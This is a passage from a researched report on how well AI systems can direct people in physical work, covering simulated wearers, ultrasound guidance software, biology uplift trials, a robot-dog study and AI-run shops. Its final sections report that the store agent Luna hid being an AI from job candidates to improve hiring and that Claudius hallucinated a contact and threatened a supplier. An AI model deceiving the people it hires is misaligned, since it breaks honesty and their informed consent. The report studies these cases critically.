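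On prevention tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly 75% of the time when asked whether the wearer should be stopped and why, but it completed 15% of the tasks in the simulator, where nobody asked. A model can infer from the question that something may be wrong, but an assistant running on someone's glasses gets no such hint. *InteractiveWorld* also cites a 2025 study by Verghese and colleagues with real participants, which found that scores on recordings did not reflect how well assistants performed live.

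### Whether simulated wearers behave like real ones

Unlike a recording, a simulator can show how a director handles the results of its own instructions. Its results are only useful, though, if the simulated follower responds roughly as a person would. *InteractiveWorld* tested this by having three people take the simulated follower's place. They worked through 36 of the tasks, six from each group, with each of four directors.

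Claude Fable 5.1 completed 13 of the 36 tasks with Gemini as the follower, and 15, 16 and 15 with the three people. For all four directors, the average completion rate with people was within 7 percentage points of the rate with Gemini, and it was slightly higher for three of them. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with every follower, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last or tied for last. The order of the other two directors depended on the follower.

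Similar totals could come from successes on different tasks, so the developers also compared results task by task for Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini and a given person got the same result on 84% of tasks on average, compared with 85% for two people, which suggests that Gemini can stand in for a person about as well as another person can. With pass rates like these, chance alone would produce agreement on about 52% of tasks.

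That agreement is encouraging but narrow. The people were acting inside the simulator, where they never fumble or drop anything, so the comparison tests whether Gemini interprets instructions as people do, not whether people can physically carry them out. It also can detect few differences between followers, because most failures start with the director misreading or forgetting something. If the director names the wrong cabinet, any obedient follower will open it. As directors improve, outcomes will depend more on the follower, and the agreement could fall.

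No one in these tests had a reason to stop cooperating, either. A real wearer may ignore advice that sounds silly or act before the sentence is finished, which would often lower the director's score. A real wearer may also correct the director without being asked, which would raise it, so it isn't obvious whether simulated scores are too high or too low. The simulator also moves in turns and shows the director the result of each command before the next one runs, so a slow model isn't penalized, although real delays caused problems in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. As the talkative followers in those tests showed, a simulated follower's conversation can be unrealistic even when its actions look sensible.

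The simulated follower is least like a real wearer in the accessibility tasks. To imitate a blind wearer, the developers withhold the images from the follower and instruct it not to make up anything a wearer might hear or feel. A blind woman in her own kitchen knows where the cupboards are, can feel along the counter for a paper bag and hears the water start to boil. She might need far less description than the simulated follower does, and she could interrupt when the director's instructions include something she already knows. But one of the tasks involves clearing up broken glass, which can't cut a simulated follower. A real wearer would need the director to give the exact position of the shard before her hand gets near it.

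## Software that guides novices' hands during ultrasound scans

Ultrasound provides some evidence on whether a machine can guide a real person's hand, which tests with simulated followers can't provide. A usable ultrasound picture depends on holding the probe at the right spot and angle, which sonographers, the specialists who do the scans, spend a long time learning to do. Several companies now make software that helps beginners position the probe during the scan. The software uses neural networks trained on ultrasound images rather than a general-purpose model, so it couldn't guide someone through an unrelated task such as making coffee.

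The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the ultrasound software Caption Guidance in 2020. According to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), it was the first software the agency authorised to guide people in real time as they capture medical images.

### From the picture to the next movement

*Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms* (Narang, Bae and colleagues, 2021) explains how the product works for heart scans. The screen first shows roughly where on the body to put the probe and what the finished picture should look like. Once the user starts scanning, the network estimates how good the picture is, how far the probe is from a better position, and which movement would improve the picture. The distance has six components, three for the probe's location and three for how it is tilted and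 turned. The network makes all these estimates from the live picture alone, with no tracker on the probe.

The user sees a meter that rises as the probe gets closer to the target. If she slides the probe towards the breastbone and the meter falls, she knows to go the other way. When the network recognises the view, the screen also shows a command, such as one to rotate the probe slowly anticlockwise. The guidance updates ten times a second. Once the picture has stayed above a quality threshold for two seconds, the software saves the recording. If that hasn't happened after two minutes, the user can save the best two seconds so far or keep trying.

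The developers built the software from scans that fifteen sonographers performed on people of varied build and health. These scans produced more than five million data points on where the probe was and what picture it gave. Sonographers and cardiologists added about 500,000 labels that rated the pictures or suggested how to move the probe. The finished network has 81 commands for reaching ten standard views of the heart.

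### Heart scans by eight nurses

In the 2021 study, Narang and colleagues had eight nurses with no ultrasound experience use the software on 240 patients at two American hospitals. The nurses first had an hour of teaching and did nine practice scans, according to *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (Wright, Soh and colleagues, 2026). Sonographers also scanned the patients, without the software. Five cardiologists, working blinded, then judged whether each scan was good enough to answer particular questions about the heart.

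The cardiologists could judge the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and check for fluid around the heart in 98.8% of the nurses' scans. They could judge the size of the right ventricle in 92.5%. Only 83% of scans were good enough to assess the tricuspid valve, and 58% to assess the large vein that enters the heart from below. The right ventricle was clear enough to assess in every patient with a body mass index below 25, but in only 85% of obese patients.

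A usable picture can still lead to the wrong diagnosis. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2026), another review, finds that most studies in this field measure only whether experts consider the images adequate. Narang and colleagues also compared what the cardiologists concluded from the nurses' scans and the sonographers' scans. Their conclusions about the size of the left ventricle matched in 95.7% of patients, but most of those patients had a ventricle of normal or borderline size. Of the 27 ventricles that looked enlarged on the sonographer's scan, eight looked normal or borderline on the nurse's. Scans by two sonographers would presumably also lead to different conclusions for some patients, so the software may not have caused all eight mismatches.

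The nurses' results didn't improve with practice. Their first ten scans were adequate for judging the left ventricle's size 98.8% of the time, and their last ten 97.5%. This suggests the results depended little on experience gained during the study, though scores so close to 100% leave hardly any room to improve.

### Lung scans by a more mixed group

Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts*, tested lung software based partly on the heart version. It gives less direction, showing a meter, a reference picture and live labels for landmarks such as the ribs and diaphragm, but leaving the user to work out which way to move the probe. The heart's complex shape lets a network infer the probe's position from the ultrasound image, which is harder with lungs. A lung scan also covers broad zones, so it doesn't need such exact angles.

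The users were 12 nurses, three medical assistants, a phlebotomist, a pharmacy technician and four doctors who already had experience with lung ultrasound. Everyone except the doctors had a half-hour presentation and two and a half hours of supervised practice, then had to complete full scans of three people. Baloescu and colleagues acknowledge that this training may make them better than the average novice.

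Novices using AI guidance scanned 176 patients with shortness of breath at four sites in 2023, and experts scanned the same patients again without AI. Five specialists judged the images. They didn't know who had done each scan or whether AI had helped, according to EBSCO's *How Smart Tech is Breathing New Life into Point-of-Care Lung Ultrasounds*, a summary for clinicians. The AI-guided scans were usable 98.3% of the time. Thom, in *AI makes lung ultrasound acquisition easy*, gives the experts' figure as 96.6%, with complete expert scans for 163 patients. Baloescu and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from 1.6 percentage points worse than the experts to 5 points better.

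Counting experienced doctors as nonexperts can't have changed the result much, because they did only 38 of the 176 scans and only three scans in the whole study were unusable. Even if all three came from the other users, those users succeeded in 135 of 138 scans, or about 98%. Speed is a bigger concern. Thom reports that an AI-guided scan took 16.5 minutes on average, which is a long time for somebody who is struggling to breathe.

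### The heart software in rural Australia

Wright and colleagues got much weaker results with Caption Health's heart ultrasound software in two rural towns and four remote communities. The ten users (six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers) had never done a heart ultrasound before. They trained for two half-days and could get feedback afterwards, including live video help from a person. They scanned 181 patients. A senior sonographer scored the images, and a second reader independently scored 126 of the scans.

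The users got good enough pictures from beside the breastbone in 72% of patients, from near the tip of the heart in 55%, and from both positions in only 45%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 98.8% from the American hospitals, because Wright and colleagues required at least half the views from each position to be good. Narang and colleagues' panel judged whether a scan could answer a particular question, and one or two good views may be enough for that. The Australian patients may also have been harder to scan, but this is hard to check without a sonographer's scans of the same people.

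Doctors' scans were better than other users', and scans done after a user's first ten were better than earlier ones. But two doctors did 110 of the 181 scans, so it is hard to separate the effect of being a doctor from the skill of those two people. When Wright and colleagues allowed for differences between users, neither medical training nor the number of scans clearly predicted quality. They conclude that the software is suited to occasional use when no sonographer is available, rather than to routinely replacing sonographers.

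### Whether the software directs or only measures

These results may be better evidence that the software can judge images than that it can direct people. It can tell a good picture from a bad one, but the nurse may be doing the rest. The software also has an option to save the best clip from a scan. Two minutes of scanning contain sixty separate two-second clips to choose from, so a nurse who ignored every command and moved the probe around the right part of the chest would still benefit. Narang and colleagues report that the nurses used this option in a high proportion of exams, and that most of the resulting scans were good enough.

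The lung study also supports the objection, since its users matched the experts without being told which way to move. The meter showed them when they were getting closer, so they could search by trial and error.

But software that grades the picture doesn't always help. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant Window Acquisition* (2026) tested software that also labels organs. Fourteen novices with 20 minutes of training and ten junior doctors with more experience scanned the abdomens of three stand-in patients with and without the software, which gave no immediate benefit. A companion study with the same design, *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users* (2026), tested heart software that also recommended ways to improve the picture. The experienced users did better with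 the software, but the novices didn't.

Twenty minutes of training may have been too little for the novices to learn to turn advice into the right hand movements. The nurses in the American heart study had practised on nine people first. If training explains the difference, the software relies on its user for part of the skill, as a sonographer giving the same advice would. The software may also have helped the novices, but by too little for a group of 14 to show.

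The two large American studies can't settle the question because neither had novices scan without the software. Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) tested a different company's software with nurses in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, but they also didn't randomise.

*Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning* (Kumar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 38 junior doctors at Stanford each borrowed a portable ultrasound device for two weeks, half with guidance software and half without. The 33 who came back for the final test scanned the same volunteer on a different make of device. Those who had practised with guidance took a median of 151 seconds to get five views of the heart, compared with 267 for the others. They missed one view in total, while the others missed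 eight. The difference is striking because the doctors had used their devices only about five times each. But the trial tested what the doctors had learned, not how well the software could direct them during a scan.

A trial could separate the effects of measurement and direction by having novices scan with the meter alone, with the meter and the commands, and with neither. Until someone runs such a trial, the safest assumption is that measurement accounts for much of the benefit, perhaps most of it in lung scans. That would still be valuable, because most of the failures in *InteractiveWorld* began with misreading or forgetting. The ultrasound software avoids many of those problems, but it required experts to label half a million examples for ten views of one organ.

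### Why guidance is easier here than elsewhere

Mistakes in scanning are easy to undo. If the user tilts the probe the wrong way, the picture gets worse for a moment, and the software bases its next estimate on the new picture, without needing a record of how the probe got there. Updates come a tenth of a second apart, so a mistake has little time to do damage. In the earlier formula for a job of many steps, the share of errors repaired would be close to one. In a kitchen, by contrast, salt can't be taken back out of tea, and the director has to keep track of whether it was added.

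The ultrasound software has a narrow goal that never changes. Hearts are in nearly the same place in almost everyone, so a drawing on the screen can show the user where to start. The model in the London flat had no such drawing and had to find the kitchen first. It also had to decide what to make the coffee with, while the ultrasound software never has to change plans because something is missing.

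The software can also determine when to stop, because the ultrasound image that guides the next movement is itself the product of the scan. A kitchen camera, by contrast, can show that a cup is full but not whether the coffee is sweet enough. In a shop, the manager's goal may be a month's profit, which depends on the weather and the competition as well as on instructions to the staff.

The people holding the probe had agreed to follow the software and had practised with it, and most already worked in health care. A friend in a kitchen may be just as willing but hasn't practised following a machine. Shop staff have customers to serve and may think they know better than the manager.

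A laboratory can have a fixed goal and people willing to follow instructions, but they often can't see the result while they work. A contaminated sample can look exactly like a clean one, and the test that reveals the contamination may come days after the mistake.

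## Laboratory trials with novices who use AI

Several research groups have tested whether AI helps beginners do practical biology. In these uplift studies, the participant has the goal and the AI advises, so they don't test whether AI can direct people. They do measure how much AI advice improves a physical result. They are more rigorous than the kitchen tests because the researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and use laboratory instruments to check what they make.

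The groups running these trials mainly want to know whether AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon. For safety, they use a *proxy task*, a harmless task that needs some of the same skills as the harmful one.

### The Los Alamos pilot

In 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced a plan to test whether a model that could see and speak would help people with laboratory work. Such a model could have watched the work and commented on it, much as the headset guide did in the kitchen. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot study at Los Alamos, which used neither voice nor vision.

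While designing the study, the researchers had volunteers try a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech. The volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to reading text. Some said it interrupted with too many questions, some disliked its voice, and some had trouble getting a good camera view of their work. It also frequently told people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

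The researchers switched to OpenAI's o1, which people queried by typing. That seemed to get rid of the red buttons, but people complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down. These results are weak evidence against voice and vision in general, because the interface was unpolished and the volunteers had little instruction in using it. Romero-Severson and colleagues still expect that an assistant for unskilled people will need to see and speak.

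Ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience took part in the comparison. Five had o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Over three days, each had to get bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA and produce a harmless protein. They worked separately, under observation, and could start again once if they failed.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished all three days, compared with one of the five without. If ChatGPT made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 26% of the time. After the second attempts, four people with ChatGPT and three without had finished. But mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, found the protein in only three of the ChatGPT group's samples and two of the other group's, as one person in each group had passed every daily check but had no detectable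 protein. A final result at least this favourable to ChatGPT would occur by chance half the time.

A specialist also offered guidance to participants who got stuck, such as help with writing another prompt, so that everyone would get through as much of the task as possible. That makes sense in a pilot, which is meant to find out where people struggle. But it means a human directed some participants for part of the task, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

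Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, since people without AI could mostly complete it, which left little room for AI to help. They recommend splitting a task into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier part, so that researchers can see where the AI made a difference. They also recommend scoring measured quantities, such as how much protein a sample contains, rather than an observer's impression of a "high yield".

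More controversially, they argue that formal significance tests make little sense for uplift studies, because people vary so much in aptitude and motivation. They prefer to collect detailed records of how people use the AI. The problem with the red buttons supports their view to some extent, since a success rate alone would not have revealed it. But even very detailed records of ten people can't separate the effect of the AI from chance differences between those who had it and those who didn't.

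### Active Site's trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a trial about fifteen times as large. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Active Site then randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

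Those models ran without safety classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests, so blocked questions probably don't explain any poor results. The AI group could switch between models and got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended. The internet group could use search engines, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions. Neither group could ask an outside expert for help.

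Together, the five tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials that don't cause disease. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how to do it. Participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

Participants knew whether they had AI, but the staff who assessed their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names, and staff assessed samples from both groups in mixed batches. Hong and colleagues registered the main comparison before the trial began and wrote the analysis code before learning who was in which group. This matters because a trial with five tasks, each measured in several ways, offers many chances to find a favorable result afterwards.

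### The main result and its uncertainty

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a *risk ratio* of 0.79, where 1 would mean no difference. The P value is 0.759, so if the models made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well relative to the other group about 76% of the time.

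The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are reasonably compatible with both a large benefit and considerable harm. The trial therefore didn't show whether AI helps with the whole sequence.

The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

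Cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing, gave a clearer comparison because more people succeeded. The success rates were 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, a ratio of 1.25. The P value was 0.059, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. Hong and colleagues made four such comparisons, one for each task after the introductory one, and chose not to adjust for multiple comparisons because each task tests a distinct skill. If AI had no effect on any of the tasks and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 22% chance of at least one P value this low.

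Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was wider. In the AI group, 79.7% succeeded, compared with 62.5% in the other group, and the P value of 0.025 was below the cutoff. This comparison is less reliable because people decided whether to keep coming after they knew which group they were in. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Together, these results make a modest benefit in cell culture fairly likely.

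Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which accounts for differences in task difficulty and personal skill and uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. A beginner with a 20% chance using the internet alone would have about a 28% chance with AI.

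The 95% *credible interval* for that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning the true figure has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the statistical model's assumptions are right. The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome only by coincidence. The same statistical model gives about an 85% probability that AI helps at all. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. The upper limit may be the most useful result, because it makes it unlikely that mid-2025 AI models tripled a beginner's chances.

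Success rates also don't count people who completed most of a task. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because the steps follow one another and a group that is ahead at one step will usually be ahead at the next. An analysis of the furthest step each person reached avoids that problem, and it puts the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. With more time, some of the people who got most of the way might have finished, or they might have got stuck at a later step.

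### How the participants used the models

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. 40% of them never uploaded an image, so they never showed a model their work. The other 60% chose when to send a picture, as the follower in London had.

Neither how much participants used the models nor how many images they uploaded predicted success at cell culture. The images might not have helped, but participants who were struggling also had more reason to ask questions and send photos, which could hide a benefit. Randomly assigning some participants to send a photo at every step would separate the two explanations.

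Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The AI group's votes for AI were divided among models from three companies, so the models might have ranked higher as a single category. Still, participants who could ask a model for help kept using videos. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do a task may teach some skills better than text does, such as sterile technique or judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

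Between the second week and the last, people who had the models came to see them as less helpful, while people who didn't have them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The trial added to an existing dispute about *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that some people thought the results confirmed that tacit knowledge limits what a beginner can do with written advice. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. The forecast depends on which explanation is right, because if the models were the obstacle, better ones would remove it quickly, but they might do little about a beginner's lack of tacit knowledge.

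The cell culture results don't fit the tacit-knowledge explanation well. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA proved much harder, and part of that task is choosing the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method of joining them, which takes no manual skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio, working with the research institute RAND, examined that choice using the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had found that 60 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to succeed, so most of the failures appeared to happen during the laboratory work.

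But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, about twice the earlier rate. In the conversations, the models often gave incorrect advice, which fits the report by Hong and colleagues that models frequently generated wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

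The recount weakens the argument from tacit knowledge but does not refute it. Seventeen people had a workable plan and still failed or ran out of time. Rodriguez and colleagues also counted only each person's last attempt, so someone who chose a correct combination, failed at the bench and then switched to a wrong one would be counted as having a bad plan. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in general, in which case the others would have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with good advice.

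These figures also don't easily explain why the AI group did no better than the internet group, because they describe only the AI group. If the internet group chose wrongly about as often, bad advice left the AI group no worse off than searching for the answer themselves. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the original way of counting requests, which the notebooks showed to be too generous.

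Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. If all 60 people had received a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. The internet group completed this task at least as often as the AI group did, so the uplift, which was not visible in the trial, would be close to a doubling at most. This is a generous estimate of what correct planning could add for people who got as far as requesting materials, but it leaves out anyone a better model might have helped to reach that point, and any help with the bench work itself.

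The reanalysis therefore gives good reason to expect more uplift from current models, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much. It replaces a bad answer with a good one at only one step of a task with many. A beginner might misunderstand the better answer, fail to ask the question that would produce it, or follow it and then spoil the sample. Only a trial of people using the newer models can measure how often these things happen. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do, since they gave participants ordinary chat interfaces and only brief training.

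### How well current models read laboratory evidence

Once the work starts, a model needs to interpret what the participant shows it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that test how well AI agents interpret raw experimental data. A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle biological samples or chemicals. OpenAI worked with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, and drew the tasks from real experiments. The tasks include photographs of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings.

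DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone relying on GPT-6 Astra for a week of laboratory work would still get many imperfect readings, any of which might ruin the result. OpenAI cautions that a higher score doesn't mean a model can make reliable judgements in a laboratory.

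Two of the failures that DeepTech describes would matter to a person following the model's instructions. In one task, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified two different patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong samples, so it selected the wrong bacterial colony. In another, its count of colonies was about 12% above the reference count because it missed some colonies but counted a larger number of empty spots as colonies. These errors partly cancel out in the total, so the 12% figure understates how often the model misjudged individual spots. The total may be good enough for an estimate, but a person directed to a particular colony could find nothing there.

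BioBasicsBench also gives the model the evidence, but many participants in the Active Site trial never sent a picture. A model that scores well on the benchmark would still have to get a beginner to take the right picture at the right time.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) found that AI agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The agents received the records that a real laboratory had at each of 20 decision points and were asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's decisions. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it unprompted. Similarly, models in *InteractiveWorld* could explain a danger when asked but didn't warn the wearer on their own. The *LabBench* scores may be somewhat too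 harsh, since an experiment the laboratory didn't choose could have been just as good.

DeepTech also reports on a test without novices, AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which seven models controlled automated equipment in real laboratories. Most of the work was finding mixtures of solutions with a target property, such as a particular colour. The equipment made each mixture a model proposed and returned a measurement, which the model used to choose the next one. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for this kind of search in simulation but 16.46 with real equipment. No person handled the samples, so poor manual technique can't explain the gap. Measurement noise and small errors in the equipment are more likely causes.

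In some runs the testers introduced a hidden error in how the equipment dispensed liquid. The error had an effect in 20 runs, and the models got back within the target range in 12 of them. In one run Claude repeated an old mixture, got a different result and concluded that something had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. A beginner's accuracy also changes from day to day, usually without anybody measuring it. A model that directs beginners would need to detect the change and stop relying on the old results.

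Tests without participants are much cheaper than an eight-week trial, and developers keep adding them. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow a newer OpenAI model can carry out on its own. Performance in AI Scientists' Last Exam dropped from simulation to real equipment, which is a reason to be careful with such scores. Romero-Severson and colleagues sensibly suggest running a few large trials with people to find out where AI makes a difference, then building cheap tests around those points.

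### Two teams and a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a small uplift study in which eight of the company's staff, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to get robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly assigned four of them to a team with Claude and four to a team without it. The teams first used the manufacturer's controller, then had to write their own software to steer the robot, and finally had to make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

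The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team finished the last task, although the team with Claude had a robot that could find the ball, walk to it and push it around.

Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude found several methods online, but false information led them to rule out the easiest one. They still had no connection by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. Without the hint, they might have completed far fewer tasks, so the one-task difference between the teams probably understates how much Claude helped.

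The team without Claude was quicker at some other tasks, including writing the program to steer the robot. But their program relied on occasional still pictures, while the Claude team's showed live video and was much easier to use. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. They had nearly worked out how to track the robot's position, but their coordinates were flipped. They switched to a different approach, which failed, and then came back and fixed the error.

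With only two teams, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from Claude and how much from the people. The team with Claude was also faster in the first phase, when they didn't use it, because by luck they got the robot's only standalone controller while the others had to download a phone app. All eight participants used Claude every day at work. Anthropic thinks the gap would probably be narrower for people less familiar with AI, who would use it less well and miss it less when they didn't have it.

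Programming a robot gives much faster feedback than laboratory biology. If the code is wrong, the robot stands still or goes the wrong way within seconds, whereas the participants at Los Alamos had to leave their bacteria overnight to see whether a step had worked. Fast feedback doesn't prevent every accident. The team with Claude told their robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

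In the robot dog experiment, Claude mainly contributed code and the robot did most of the physical work, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Claude can direct people in manual work. Anthropic presents it as the next step after an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop and relied on people for everything physical. Anthropic and Andon Labs have also developed Drone-Bench, which tests how well models can use a flying drone.

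## An AI that manages shop staff

An AI agent that runs a shop has to direct staff whose only stake in the owner's goal is their wages. Staff may argue, forget instructions or leave the shop to buy snacks.

### Buying labour by the hour

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in 2025 in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, the company behind Blueprint-Bench 2. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. According to its prompt, it could pay people at Andon Labs an hourly fee to restock or inspect the shop, and could ask them questions for free.

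The agent has to notice what it can't do itself, decide whether an hour of someone's time is worth the fee, describe the job, and keep track of whether the person did it. Questions are free, so a sensible agent would ask what it could before paying anyone to act. The set-up doesn't test whether the agent can find workers or persuade them to help, because Andon Labs supplied willing people who knew about the experiment.

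Claudius failed at least once to keep track of what it had delegated. On 31 March it hallucinated a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When an employee there pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know why this happened.

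Most of the other failures that Anthropic reports involve customers and prices. Customers talked Claudius into giving them discounts and free items, including a tungsten cube. Claudius announced an end to discount codes but resumed them within days. The shop made no money. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests. The company expects better prompts and tools to fix many of these failures, and considers AI middle managers plausible. However, an AI that gives in to customers may also give in to the staff it manages.

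### From the job advert to the opening weekend

Andon Labs then gave an agent a real shop and real employees. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It gave the agent, Luna, $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna also has a phone line, email and security cameras. According to SFist, a local news site, Luna originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. People helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with. Luna chose to sell books, candles, games and prints, and the shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026.

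Claw Times, drawing on Andon Labs' launch post, reports that within five minutes Luna had profiles on three job sites and had written a job description. More than 100 people applied, and Luna interviewed about 20 of them by video call with its camera off.

Accounts differ on what Luna told job candidates about itself. SFist reported that Luna neglected to tell the people it hired that an AI would be their boss, which sounds like an oversight. According to Andon Labs' own account, which daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* summarises, Luna deliberately kept quiet when it judged that the truth would hurt its chances of hiring someone. When the company questioned this, Luna replied that mentioning it in the advert would confuse candidates and probably put off good ones. Claw Times, which also draws on NBC News, reports that Luna disclosed that it was an AI only if a candidate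 asked directly. One man who got a job said he had asked whether he would speak to a human during the hiring process, and Luna told him no.

An applicant who accepts the job believing the manager is human has not agreed to work for an AI, so the number of people Luna recruited is weak evidence of how many would knowingly do so. Andon Labs could have measured the effect of disclosure by having Luna say it was an AI in some adverts and not others, though withholding this from applicants raises questions of consent.

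Luna also made practical mistakes. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an April entry in an incident register, mentions an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan and attributes it to a system error. Luna then failed to schedule anyone for a shift on the opening weekend. SFist reports that the shift was on opening day, while Metodo Viral, a less reliable source, reports that it was on Saturday, the day after the grand opening. Luna contacted its new employees and got one to come in at the last minute.

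The employee came in at short notice on a weekend, which is better evidence of the AI's influence than an ordinary shift would be, because it meant agreeing to a new request rather than keeping to a schedule. But this was only one request, and the employee had just started a paid job and probably wanted to make a good impression.

### A lenient manager

In Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, including about staff schedules, mostly without human input, and to ask "the Board" for help when its tools break or it is unsure of its strategy. Luna wrote the post after someone online asked for logs separating the human decisions from the AI's, but a summary by the agent under test is much weaker evidence than those logs would be.

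The staff found Luna easy to work for. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity" (*the first human fired by ai*, 2026). According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), Luna was generous with days off and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees checked for compliance themselves. In those cases the employees were correcting Luna, much as the Londoner corrected his model when he moved the pan.

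One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human* quotes from the logs that Andon Labs published. When the employee wrote that they would arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem and told them not to rush, and the employee clocked in at 11:08. One Sunday, when working alone, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late.

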